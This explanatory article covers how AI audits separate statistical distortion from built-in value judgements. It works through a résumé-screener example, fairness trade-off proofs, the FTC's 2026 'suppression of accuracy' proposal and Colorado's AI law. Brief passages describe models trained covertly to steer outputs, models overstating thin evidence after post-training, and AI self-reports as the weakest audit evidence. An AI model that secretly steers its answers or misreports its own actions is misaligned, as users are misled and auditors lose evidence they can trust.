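# How auditors test AI outputs for distortion and embedded value judgements

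## What distortion and embedded value judgements are, and who checks for them

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort job applicants, price loans, flag suspected fraud and, increasingly, write analysis that people read before making decisions. An AI audit examines such a system against stated criteria and reports the result. Researchers use the word "auditor" broadly, to include company employees, accountants, officials, academics and reporters who do this work.

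Auditors of AI outputs look for two kinds of problem. A *distortion* occurs when a system's outputs systematically depart from a stated target. An *embedded value judgement* is a choice built into the system that facts alone do not settle, such as which of two mistakes is worse. People often call both "bias", but they need different remedies. Better data can often reduce a distortion, but data alone cannot settle how many good applicants an employer may reasonably turn away.

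### Distortion, random error and unwelcome results

Suppose an insurance company receives 1,000 applications a month for jobs handling claims. It buys a résumé screener, a program trained on the records of past employees. The screener gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, meant to predict how well they would be doing the job after a year. Applicants who score above a cut-off go to a recruiter, and the rest get a rejection email.

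*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates systematic distortion from random error, which may mislead on any one occasion but "balances out on the average". An auditor can use this difference to check whether errors in a set of scores are systematic. Suppose a company knows how 400 past hires later performed, and individual scores typically miss by about 10 points in either direction. If the misses are random, their average should lie within about one point of zero, because the standard error of the average is 10/√400, or half a point. If 400 hires who once took a career break scored 6 points too low on average, chance is not a plausible explanation.

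The overall average error can hide a distortion. A screener that scores half the applicants 3 points too high and the other half 3 points too low has an average error of zero. Random error can also do harm, because an applicant who loses 12 points by chance can lose an interview.

A result can also be accurate but unwelcome. Suppose the job involves driving to damaged houses, and the screener passes few applicants from the city centre because few of them can drive. The score measures its target accurately, so anyone who dislikes the outcome has to argue about the target (does every claims handler need to drive?) or about the law. US courts recognise "disparate impact", which Schwartz and colleagues describe as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, so the owner of an accurate screener can still be sued. An owner who defends a result as an uncomfortable truth also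 needs evidence, because the owner of a distorted screener could offer the same defence. Only a check against something other than the training records can distinguish the two cases.

### The screener's design, step by step

Nobody can measure "doing the job well" directly, so developers pick a measurable proxy as the system's target. A company that picks claims closed per week has decided, perhaps without any discussion, to value speed over care. Years until resignation would mark down good employees who left to look after a parent. Schwartz and colleagues place such decisions in a "pre-design" stage, along with the question of whether the problem needs AI at all, and they stress that it matters who has the power to make them. Auditors usually arrive too late to ask whether AI is needed. Galdon Clavell (2023) concedes in *Checklist for AI Auditing*, written for the European Data Protection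 Board's pool of experts, that an audit starts from an existing system and so does not prompt anyone to ask whether it should exist.

**Data collection.** Suppose the company settles on the rating that a manager gives each employee after a year. It has ratings only for people it hired, so its records contain no evidence that people like those it rejected would have done well. If most past hires came from two nearby universities, a score for anyone else is partly a guess. This can happen without any prejudice. The developers also have to judge how far back to go. Ten years of records give them more to work with, but the oldest records reflect the staff the company wanted ten years ago.

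A **label** is the recorded answer for each training example, here the manager's rating. If managers rate part-timers half a point lower for the same work, the trained screener will reproduce that bias. Testing it against ratings that the developers held back will not reveal the problem, because those ratings have the same bias, and the screener will look very accurate. Exposing the bias requires ground truth, which is a correct answer established independently. For instance, the company could have reviewers re-mark a sample of claim files without knowing who handled them.

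**The training objective.** Training adjusts the model to make some quantity as small as possible, commonly the average squared gap between score and rating. Suppose 95% of the records belong to people with unbroken careers and 5% to people with a career break. Then

total error = 0.95 × (error for unbroken careers) + 0.05 × (error for career breaks).

A change that cuts the majority's error by one unit lowers the total as long as it adds fewer than 19 units to the minority's. Counting every record equally therefore determines whose errors matter most to the result, even though it looks neutral.

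**The cut-off.** Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants would in fact do the job well.

| Cut-off | Pass | Good applicants among them | False negative rate (good applicants missed) | False positive rate (others passed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 150 | 120 | 80 of 200, or 40% | 30 of 800, or about 4% |
| 60 | 300 | 170 | 30 of 200, or 15% | 130 of 800, or about 16% |

Lowering the cut-off rescues 50 good applicants and costs 100 extra wasted interviews. It is worth doing only if missing a good applicant is more than twice as bad as wasting an interview. The table cannot settle that ratio, and the recruiter and the applicant would probably give different answers. Somebody at the company, or at the vendor, picked a number anyway. (Comparing error rates between groups brings in a further difficulty, since mathematicians have proved that several attractive measures of fairness conflict.)

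*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a hiring tool that spreads its results over several pages, which makes recruiters much more likely to contact the candidates on page one. If each page lists twenty names, candidates 20 and 21 may have quite different chances of being contacted even if their scores differ by only a fifth of a point, far less than the tool's ordinary error. An auditor who looked only at the scores would miss this effect of the display.

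### The same chain in a language model

If the company replaces the scorer with a language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant, there is no longer one number to compare with later performance, and the design choices are in different places.

If the training text contains little about Ghanaian insurance qualifications, the paragraphs on applicants who hold them will be vague or wrong in a consistent way. The developers' decisions about which text to filter out are also partly judgements about what deserves attention. Post-training, the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, rewards some answers over others. If the people rating sample answers like confident prose, the model will tend to overstate thin evidence. Written rules at this stage can also settle contested matters, such as how much weight an old criminal conviction should get.

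The system prompt contains standing instructions that the company using the model places ahead of each request, usually out of the reader's sight. An instruction such as "Favour candidates with a stable work history" is a hiring policy, and the recruiter who reads the finished paragraph may never learn that it exists. In retrieval, software looks up documents and adds them to the request. If the search keeps returning a job description from 2019, every paragraph will be skewed in the same way.

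Auditors usually test the model alone, which will not catch problems that arise in the prompt or in retrieval, since both lie outside the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

### Two classifications of bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), sorted bias by when it enters a system. *Pre-existing* bias comes from institutions and attitudes that predate the system, such as the managers' tendency to discount part-timers. *Technical* bias comes from technical limits and workarounds, such as a screen with room for only twenty names. *Emergent* bias appears in use, when the users or the world no longer match what the designers assumed. For example, the insurance company might start using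 its screener to choose fraud investigators, or applicants might start writing résumés with chatbots.

Schwartz and colleagues instead sort bias by its source. *Systemic* bias lies in institutional practices that favour some groups, whether or not anyone intends it. *Statistical and computational* bias comes from unrepresentative samples and from the way a model simplifies its data. *Human* bias comes from mental shortcuts, for example when a recruiter sees a score of 71 and lets it influence how they read the résumé.

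The two schemes can classify the same bias differently. Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 scheme treats the part-timer discount as pre-existing bias. Under NIST's scheme, it is systemic bias if company policy is to reward hours at the desk, and human bias if managers merely believe those hours should be rewarded. Emergent bias is a class of its own in the 1996 scheme but a single entry under statistical bias in NIST's chart. The older scheme is more useful for reminding auditors to check again after launch, while NIST's is more useful for deciding whom to interview.

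Neither scheme cleanly separates distortions from value judgements. Friedman and Nissenbaum call a system biased only if it discriminates systematically and *unfairly*, which puts a value judgement inside the definition. Schwartz and colleagues start with the statistical idea of bias, but add that it does not cover every risk and that some bias is deliberate and useful.

### What an audit needs

Accountants defined the parts of an audit long before anyone audited software. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, lists five elements: three separate parties, a subject that someone can examine, criteria to judge it by, enough suitable evidence, and a written report. The three parties are the auditor, whoever is responsible for the subject, and the people who will rely on the report. The auditor's independence depends on keeping these parties separate.

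The *subject* of an audit needs careful definition. Galdon Clavell distinguishes the model (the trained scorer), the system (the whole piece of software around it) and the process (everything from an application's arrival to the decision and its use). A highly accurate model can still do harm once it is part of a process, so "we audited the screener" doesn't specify which of the three the auditor examined.

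The *audit criterion* is the standard for judging the output. ICAEW's *The five elements* asks for criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The screener should be fair" fails because two competent auditors could apply it and disagree. A usable criterion might require an impact ratio of at least 0.8, a figure from US employment guidelines, for each sex and ethnic group. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Even this criterion leaves room for judgement. Lam and colleagues ask auditors to examine why a company counted interviews rather than hires as "selection", or the reverse. Schwartz and colleagues warn that equal results between groups can hide the fact that a particular test shuts out a disabled applicant.

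Who wrote the criterion also matters. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* reserves the word "audit" for checks against outside standards and calls a check against a firm's own goals an "assessment". Its example is a privacy assessment that Google submitted, which suggested perfect compliance while courts were ruling against the company's services. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors should set the metrics themselves, not just confirm the ones a company has chosen.

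To gather evidence, auditors can test the system themselves or check tests that the company ran. Lam and colleagues mostly favour checking, because it is cheaper across dozens of systems and because auditors who run the tests end up assessing their own work. They grant that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. That protection seems to matter more when the company has a reason to choose tests that make its system look good.

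Someone has to ask who could have altered the records. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence from 0, for an AI system's own account of what it did, to 3, for records that nobody could have fabricated without detection. It adds that a record can be authentic but incomplete. A tamper-proof log of the screener's scores omits applicants whose files failed to upload, so each record should include a description of the population it covers and what it leaves out.

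*Independence* is also a matter of degree. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale it runs from self-review, through a second team under the same boss and an outside firm that the audited company pays, to an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays. They add a less familiar requirement for audits in which one AI system checks another: the two should not share components that fail together. If each misses a given fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

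probability that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 20%, two independent checkers both miss the fault 4% of the time. At ρ = 0.5 the figure is 12%, and at ρ = 1 it is 20%, so the second checker adds nothing. Using a checker from a different vendor may help less than expected. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine language-model judges from seven model families whose combined votes were worth roughly two independent ones.

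The *report* should let a reader reconstruct all this. Lam and colleagues want it to show publicly whether the system met each criterion, what the overall outcome was, and what formal opinion the auditor reached. It should also convey how sure the auditor is. INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the standard for national audit offices, states that no audit can provide absolute assurance.

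### Who the auditors are

Papers label auditors inconsistently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls an auditor "external" if the company hires them from outside and "third-party" if it does not hire them. *AI auditing* (2024) calls anyone with a contract "internal". The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to hire independent auditors, who are therefore external in the first paper and internal in the second. Asking what an auditor could see and whom they answer to is safer than relying on the label.

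| Auditor | What they can usually see | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Code, training data, records, colleagues | The organisation's managers and board |
| Model validator (checks a model for the institution using it, independently of its developers) | The model and its documentation, with less detail if a vendor built it | The same institution, often with a regulator looking on |
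| External auditor | Whatever the contract or the law opens up | The client who pays, and readers who rely on the report |
| Public audit office | Records of public bodies, within its legal mandate | The legislature and the public |
| Regulator | Documents and data it has legal power to demand | The law, the courts and the government |
| Academic researcher | Public outputs and test queries, sometimes data that a law makes available | Peers, university and funders |
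| Journalist | Public outputs and test queries, plus leaks and interviews | Editors and readers |

An internal auditor or validator could find that the résumé screener marks down part-timers, because they can read the managers' ratings. However, *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that the public and other outside parties do not regard internal audits as credible or independent. A journalist could send in pairs of made-up résumés and show that a career break lowers the score. Researchers call this black-box access, the ability to query a system without seeing inside it. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least this access, because it lets the auditor attribute the results to the system with certainty. They accept that it reveals nothing about the developers' intentions or whether the developers followed good practice, so the journalist would not learn why a career break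 lowers the score. A public audit office would have no role at the insurer unless public money were involved.

So the people who can examine a system most closely tend to answer to its owner. Other industries have found ways to reduce this problem. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) compared audit schemes in areas ranging from children's toys to nursing homes. Every scheme had some way to obtain confidential information, and wherever the audited company chose and paid its own third-party auditor, there was a system for accrediting those auditors. Fewer than half required companies to change auditors periodically.

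## Why some value judgements cannot be removed, and the dispute over correcting outputs

The insurer's choice between a cut-off of 70 and one of 60 depended on how much worse it is to miss a good applicant than to waste an interview. Philosophers of science were debating such choices long before résumé screeners existed, and their argument explains why more data cannot remove the need for them. A short algebraic proof shows something similar about measures of fairness. In the United States the question is now a legal one, and officials disagree about whether a company that adjusts its system's outputs to narrow a gap between groups is correcting the system or corrupting it.

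### Inductive risk and the cut-off

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted far more evidence for the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than for the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

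A program that sorts cases runs this risk thousands of times a day. Suppose the insurer also has a program that estimates the probability *q* that a claim is fraudulent, and someone must decide which claims to flag for investigation. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (investigating an honest customer) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (paying a fraudster), and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging a claim then has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × C_FP, and paying it has an expected cost of *q* × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

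(1 − *q*) × C_FP < *q* × C_FN, or in other words when *q* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A claim with a 30% chance of fraud is therefore paid under the first weighting and sent to an investigator under the second, although both use the same estimate of 30%.

An auditor can also use the formula in reverse, to infer from a cut-off how its developer weighed the two mistakes. A cut-off of *t* makes sense only if a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm, so a company that flags claims at 0.9 is treating a false alarm as nine times worse than a miss. Many software packages default to 0.5, and a developer who keeps that default has weighed the two mistakes equally, perhaps without noticing. In the résumé screener example, one in three of the applicants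 who scored between 60 and 70 would have done the job well, so the formula gives the same two-to-one ratio as the earlier count.

This assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so that about 30% of the claims scored at 0.3 are fraudulent. It also assumes that the company can act on every case above the cut-off. If it has only ten investigators, the number of cases they have time to investigate will determine the cut-off, and whoever decided the size of the team will have made the trade-off without using the formula.

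### Could the system just report a probability?

Richard Jeffrey gave the standard objection in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. The same batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, for example, and no single standard of proof suits both uses.

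This is good advice for software, within limits. A vendor that supplies a calibrated probability and makes the customer choose the cut-off has at least made the judgement visible. But many systems apply a cut-off themselves. The résumé screener does so when it sends a rejection email, and a language model does so when it calls someone "a strong candidate", but the reader of that description can't find out where the cut-off lies.

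Rudner had already replied that "the probability is 30%" is itself a hypothesis that the scientist has to accept. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim, and the dispute remains unsettled. Heather Douglas found a stronger reply in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at what scientists do before they have a probability to report. In one long-running case, pathologists three times examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, and their tumour counts differed. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes dioxin look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while counting them as harmless risks leaving people exposed. Any probability calculated from the counts already reflects that decision.

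The fraud program has borderline cases too. Some past claimants withdrew when the insurer asked questions, and nobody established whether they were lying. If the developers label those claims as fraud, the program will give every later claim a higher probability of fraud. The developers also have to decide whether to discard incomplete records, and which of two equally accurate models to keep when the models make mistakes about different people. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson uses arguments like these against the common idea that values enter machine learning only through the data and the final decision.

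An auditor who wants to question a choice built into a system may find nobody who made it. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes how psychiatrists used to help select the features a program would learn from, such as the thickness of the brain's cortex. An auditor can ask a psychiatrist about a feature like that, but newer systems construct their own features, often in ways that nobody can connect to the standards of the discipline.

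In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a person demands, but not to replace it. A manager who dreads paying fraudsters may reasonably flag claims with an estimated fraud probability of 0.2, but may not record a probability of 0.6 when the evidence supports 0.3.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

Johnson's main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Johnson sees the dispute over its fairness as a continuation of the argument about inductive risk. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that one such program, COMPAS, had wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. The vendor replied that a high-risk label meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*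 (2017) why both claims could be true at once.

The proof uses four quantities for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who are truly positive (who do reoffend, or did commit fraud).
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are truly positive.
- FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates, as in the cut-off table: the share of true positives missed and the share of true negatives wrongly flagged.

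In a group of *N* people there are *pN* true positives, and the system catches *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who are truly negative gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the last two factors match and the first does not. Their false positive rates therefore have to differ (unless the system makes no false accusations at all, or catches nobody). Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with PPV at 0.8 and FNR at 0.2 in both:

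| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Truly positive | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Truly negative | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500, or 20% | 40/800, or 5% |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in group B. The company could require that only 5% of innocent people be flagged in each group, which allows 25 wrong flags in group A. If flags must stay equally reliable in both groups, it can then make only 100 correct flags in group A, and it misses 80% of the people it should flag there instead of 20%. If it somehow still caught 400 of them, a flag would be right 94% of the time in group A and 80% of the time in group B. Investigators would then have reason to treat the two groups' flags differently.

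Moving from flags to scores does not get around the problem. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Suppose the scores are calibrated in each group, so that a group's average score equals its base rate. Suppose too that true positives have the same average score *x* in both groups, and true negatives the same average score *y*. Then in each group

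*p* = *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *x* + *y*) = *y*.

That equation has only one solution for *p*, so the groups must have the same base rate. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.

### What the proof leaves open

These results show a conflict between particular measures. They don't prove that fair algorithms are impossible or that complaints about disparities are confused, although people sometimes cite them as proof of one or the other. The size of the conflict depends on the groups' base rates and on how accurate the predictions are. With base rates of 22% and 20% in place of 50% and 20%, the false positive rates would be about 5.6% and 5%, a gap that few people would object to. Better prediction also shrinks the conflict. If PPV rose to 0.95 and FNR fell to 0.05, the original two groups would have false positive rates of 5% and 1.25%.

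The proof also takes the base rates as given, but an auditor shouldn't, because the recorded label may be a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure. Police records show who was arrested, not who committed a crime, and the insurer's managers underrated part-timers. Such distortions can account for some or all of a difference in recorded base rates.

The algebra also does not determine which measure to relax. An honest customer under investigation probably cares most about the false positive rate, and the investigator about how often flags are correct. Someone has to choose between these measures or accept a compromise that satisfies neither.

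### The federal case against altered outputs

In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he objects that state laws increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models". His only example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he says "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He gave the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

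The FTC missed that deadline by almost four months. It published its proposal on 1 July 2026, and the commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on it until the end of the month (FTC, 2026). The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive under that section if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision.

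*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best answer that technology and resources allow, and customers reasonably believe them. A company that steers its system towards another goal without saying so therefore misleads its customers, and it cannot use a state law as a defence. The FTC's example is a developer who secretly trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts. Hallucinations, the false statements that models make because of technical limits, are not in themselves deceptive.

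The proposal lets a company pursue other goals if it says so clearly enough. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that a line in the terms of service would not be enough, and that the disclosure must be more prominent the further the system departs from what users expect. The commissioners cite a finding that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking on AI answers. If that is roughly right, hidden steering could mislead many people.

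Kevin Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the previous FTC chair, Lina Khan, points out that the legal theory covers statements about models, not the models' outputs. According to Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, a company may build a chatbot with progressive politics as long as it does not claim or imply otherwise. On that reading, the proposal mostly concerns undisclosed value judgements, and a rule requiring companies to disclose them is easy to defend. However, the proposal's title refers to the "suppression of accuracy", which presupposes that the output was accurate before anyone adjusted it.

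### Is the disparity the distortion, or is its correction?

The résumé screener shows how much that presupposition matters. Suppose the screener gives each of 100 part-time applicants a 30% chance of doing the job well. The cut-off is 50%, but the company notices that few part-timers get through and decides to pass all 100.

| | Mistakes if the company rejects all 100 | Mistakes if it passes all 100 |
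|---|---|---|
| The true chance is 30% | 30 | 70 |
| The true chance is 60%, and biased ratings lowered the scores | 60 | 40 |

The adjustment made the system less accurate if the scores were right, but more accurate if the managers' ratings had made them too low. The gap between the groups looks the same in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell from the gap alone which one applies, but could find out by having the claim files re-marked blind.

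Opponents of the proposal are mostly thinking of the second case. In a joint letter led by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), the chief legal officers of 20 states and the District of Columbia argue that AI outputs are not neutral to begin with, since developers shape them at every stage. They cite genetic risk scores that work less well for nonwhite patients because the training data came from a racially uniform group. They also cite iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected older applicants. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* also rejects the idea that removing bias always reduces accuracy, and the bottom row of the table is enough to disprove that idea.

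But the attorneys general go further, and write that none of the changes companies make to comply with the law reduces accuracy, which is too strong, as the top row shows. They defend such changes better elsewhere in their letter, where they describe each legal duty as a value judgement that legislatures have made through the democratic process. A society may decide that wider access to jobs is worth some extra mistakes in hiring, but it should then admit to those mistakes.

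Douglas's rule about evidence applies here too. Moving a cut-off changes what a company does with a probability of 0.3, but it doesn't change the probability itself. Reporting that probability as 0.6 to produce a preferred result would be false, as would the output of the model in the FTC's example, which rewrites history. A related federal law has forbidden employers since 1991 to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, based on race or sex. An employer that wants to narrow a gap between groups has to use other means, such as fixing the ratings or dropping a requirement that the job doesn't need.

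### Language models have no unaltered version

In a joint comment, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) accept that "accuracy" has a clear meaning for a program that diagnoses disease, because someone can check the diagnosis. They find the term less clear for a program that judges job applications, and call it incoherent for a language model as a whole. A language model learns patterns in text, and in the strictest technical sense it is accurate if it reproduces those patterns. It becomes useful only after post-training, when developers decide which answers to reward, so there is no earlier, purely factual version to go back to.

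This is a strong objection to the executive order's phrase "truthful outputs", which suggests that the model already contained a finished answer before a state made somebody change it. It is a weaker objection to checking answers one at a time, because the three groups agree that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong. A model that consistently gets one kind of fact wrong is distorted, whatever the reason.

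Free-market groups that dislike state AI laws also opposed the FTC's plan. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws, most of them in the states, and supports one national standard set by Congress, but it warns the FTC against policing speech. The Cato Institute thinks Colorado's law burdens developers' free speech and that the FTC's remedy might burden it more. It asks whether the agency could have sued Fox News over its old slogan "Fair & Balanced". The International Center for Law & Economics concluded from what the major AI providers tell their customers that the FTC may have no viable basis for a case.

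The America First Policy Institute backs the executive order and wants a federal framework that separates protections such as child safety from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) shares the FTC's premise that people now depend on AI for financial, legal and medical help, so the integrity of these systems is a consumer protection matter. One can accept that premise and still doubt that the FTC can tell an ideological distortion from an honest answer the commissioners dislike.

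Cato illustrates this doubt with Anthropic's Fable 5 model. After the Trump administration blocked the model over safety concerns, Anthropic released it again with filters that send some dangerous questions to weaker models. Users who ask those questions get worse answers than the main model could give, and Cato suggests that this would count as deceptive steering. Disclosure is a defence, so it would count only if users had no clear notice of the practice. Still, the example shows that the theory reaches well beyond politics. Cato also asks how the FTC would tell a deliberate distortion from a hallucination. Output tests alone could rarely settle that, because either can produce the same wrong answer, so the FTC would need evidence of what the developers intended.

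### Colorado's law and the claim that federal law overrides it

By the time the FTC published its proposal, Colorado had already replaced the law that Trump complained about. That law, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 and required companies that used AI for important decisions to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law compelled developers to discriminate. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it.

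Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Scace (2026) explains in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the emphasis has moved from preventing discrimination to giving people notice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes transparency and documentation duties, and consumer rights, that apply when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

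Part of the revised law still concerns discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it voids contract terms that would shift the cost of a party's own discriminatory use of these tools to someone else, such as from a vendor to its customer or the reverse. The FTC says that the revised law still raises many of the same concerns, because an AI company might be held liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product. A developer worried about liability might then tone down its system's outputs in advance, but that is a prediction about how companies will behave, since the statute does not require anyone to produce a false result.

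The legal argument for overriding Colorado's law looks weak. The FTC concedes that its governing statute contains no clause displacing state law, so it has to show a conflict. The plainest kind is when nobody can obey both laws, but Moriarty points out that a company could obey both here by telling users that it adjusts outputs to comply with state law. The remaining argument is that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the purposes of the federal one. Arnold & Porter think the FTC might argue that state laws push developers into changes too complicated to disclose properly. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this kind of argument "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

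The attorneys general add that only Congress or the courts can decide that a federal law displaces a state one. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF similarly argue that a policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but does not bind anyone. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version of its statement by early December 2026, so its reading remains a proposal.

### Disparate impact after the federal retreat

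An older dispute about disparate impact underlies this one. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote them into statute in 1991. A worker first has to show that a practice produces a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well and do less harm.

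The insurer could therefore defend its driving requirement if claims handlers drive to damaged houses, but not if they work at a desk. This makes it hard to argue that disparate impact law itself demands false results, at least in employment. A company may still overcorrect to avoid a lawsuit in which it would have to prove its defence, and this seems to be the most plausible version of the federal government's worry.

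The Trump administration has largely stopped bringing these cases. Under Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, federal agencies must give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under federal employment law, and states can enforce their own laws.

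A company can thus face conflicting pressures. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that under the proposal a company could be deceiving consumers even if its undisclosed goal was to comply with anti-discrimination law. The ACLU (2026) objects to that possibility, and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

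Banks have particular reason to worry, because many already test their credit models for disparities and adjust the results. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) advises them to consider whether regulators could call those adjustments "suppressing accuracy". A bank has a good defence if repayment records show that its old scores underrated a group, because the adjustment made the scores more accurate. If it changed the scores only to even out approval rates, its defence would have to be that it had told its customers.

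## What design records and documentation reveal

Somebody at the insurance company decided that the résumé screener should predict managers' ratings, and probably left a record of that decision in a project proposal, an email to a vendor or the minutes of a meeting. An auditor who finds it can learn who made the choice, what alternatives they considered and what reason they gave, which tests of the screener's outputs could not show. The FTC would need this kind of record to tell deliberate steering from a technical failure.

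Auditors who read design records for value judgements first ask who chose the target, who labelled the data and under what instructions, which mistakes the developers treated as worse, which groups they tested, and what they left out. Gaps in the records are also evidence. If a file has ten pages on software libraries but no explanation of why the cut-off is 60, the developers may not have realised that the cut-off was a decision. They may also have decided it informally without recording why, so the auditor has to ask before drawing conclusions.

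### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard record for training data in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which they first circulated in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a sheet of operating characteristics with each component. A datasheet records the data's purpose, contents and suitable uses, how people collected, cleaned and labelled them, and who distributes and maintains them. It also covers who paid for the work, what the collectors earned and what information is missing. A datasheet for the screener's training data would have to state that the records cover only people the company hired.

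Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the equivalent for a trained model in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card gives the model's intended use, its training and test data, the measures and cut-offs its developers chose, ethical considerations and known limits. It also breaks down test results by group and combinations of groups. Their sample card describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

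A system card covers a whole product. Meta published an early one in 2022 for the software that ranks posts on Instagram. Since OpenAI issued a system card for GPT-4 in 2023, the term has mostly meant the long report a developer releases with a major language model. Most of the report covers tests of capability and safety.

### Reading the card for Claude Sonnet 5

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 shows how much an auditor can learn from this kind of document.

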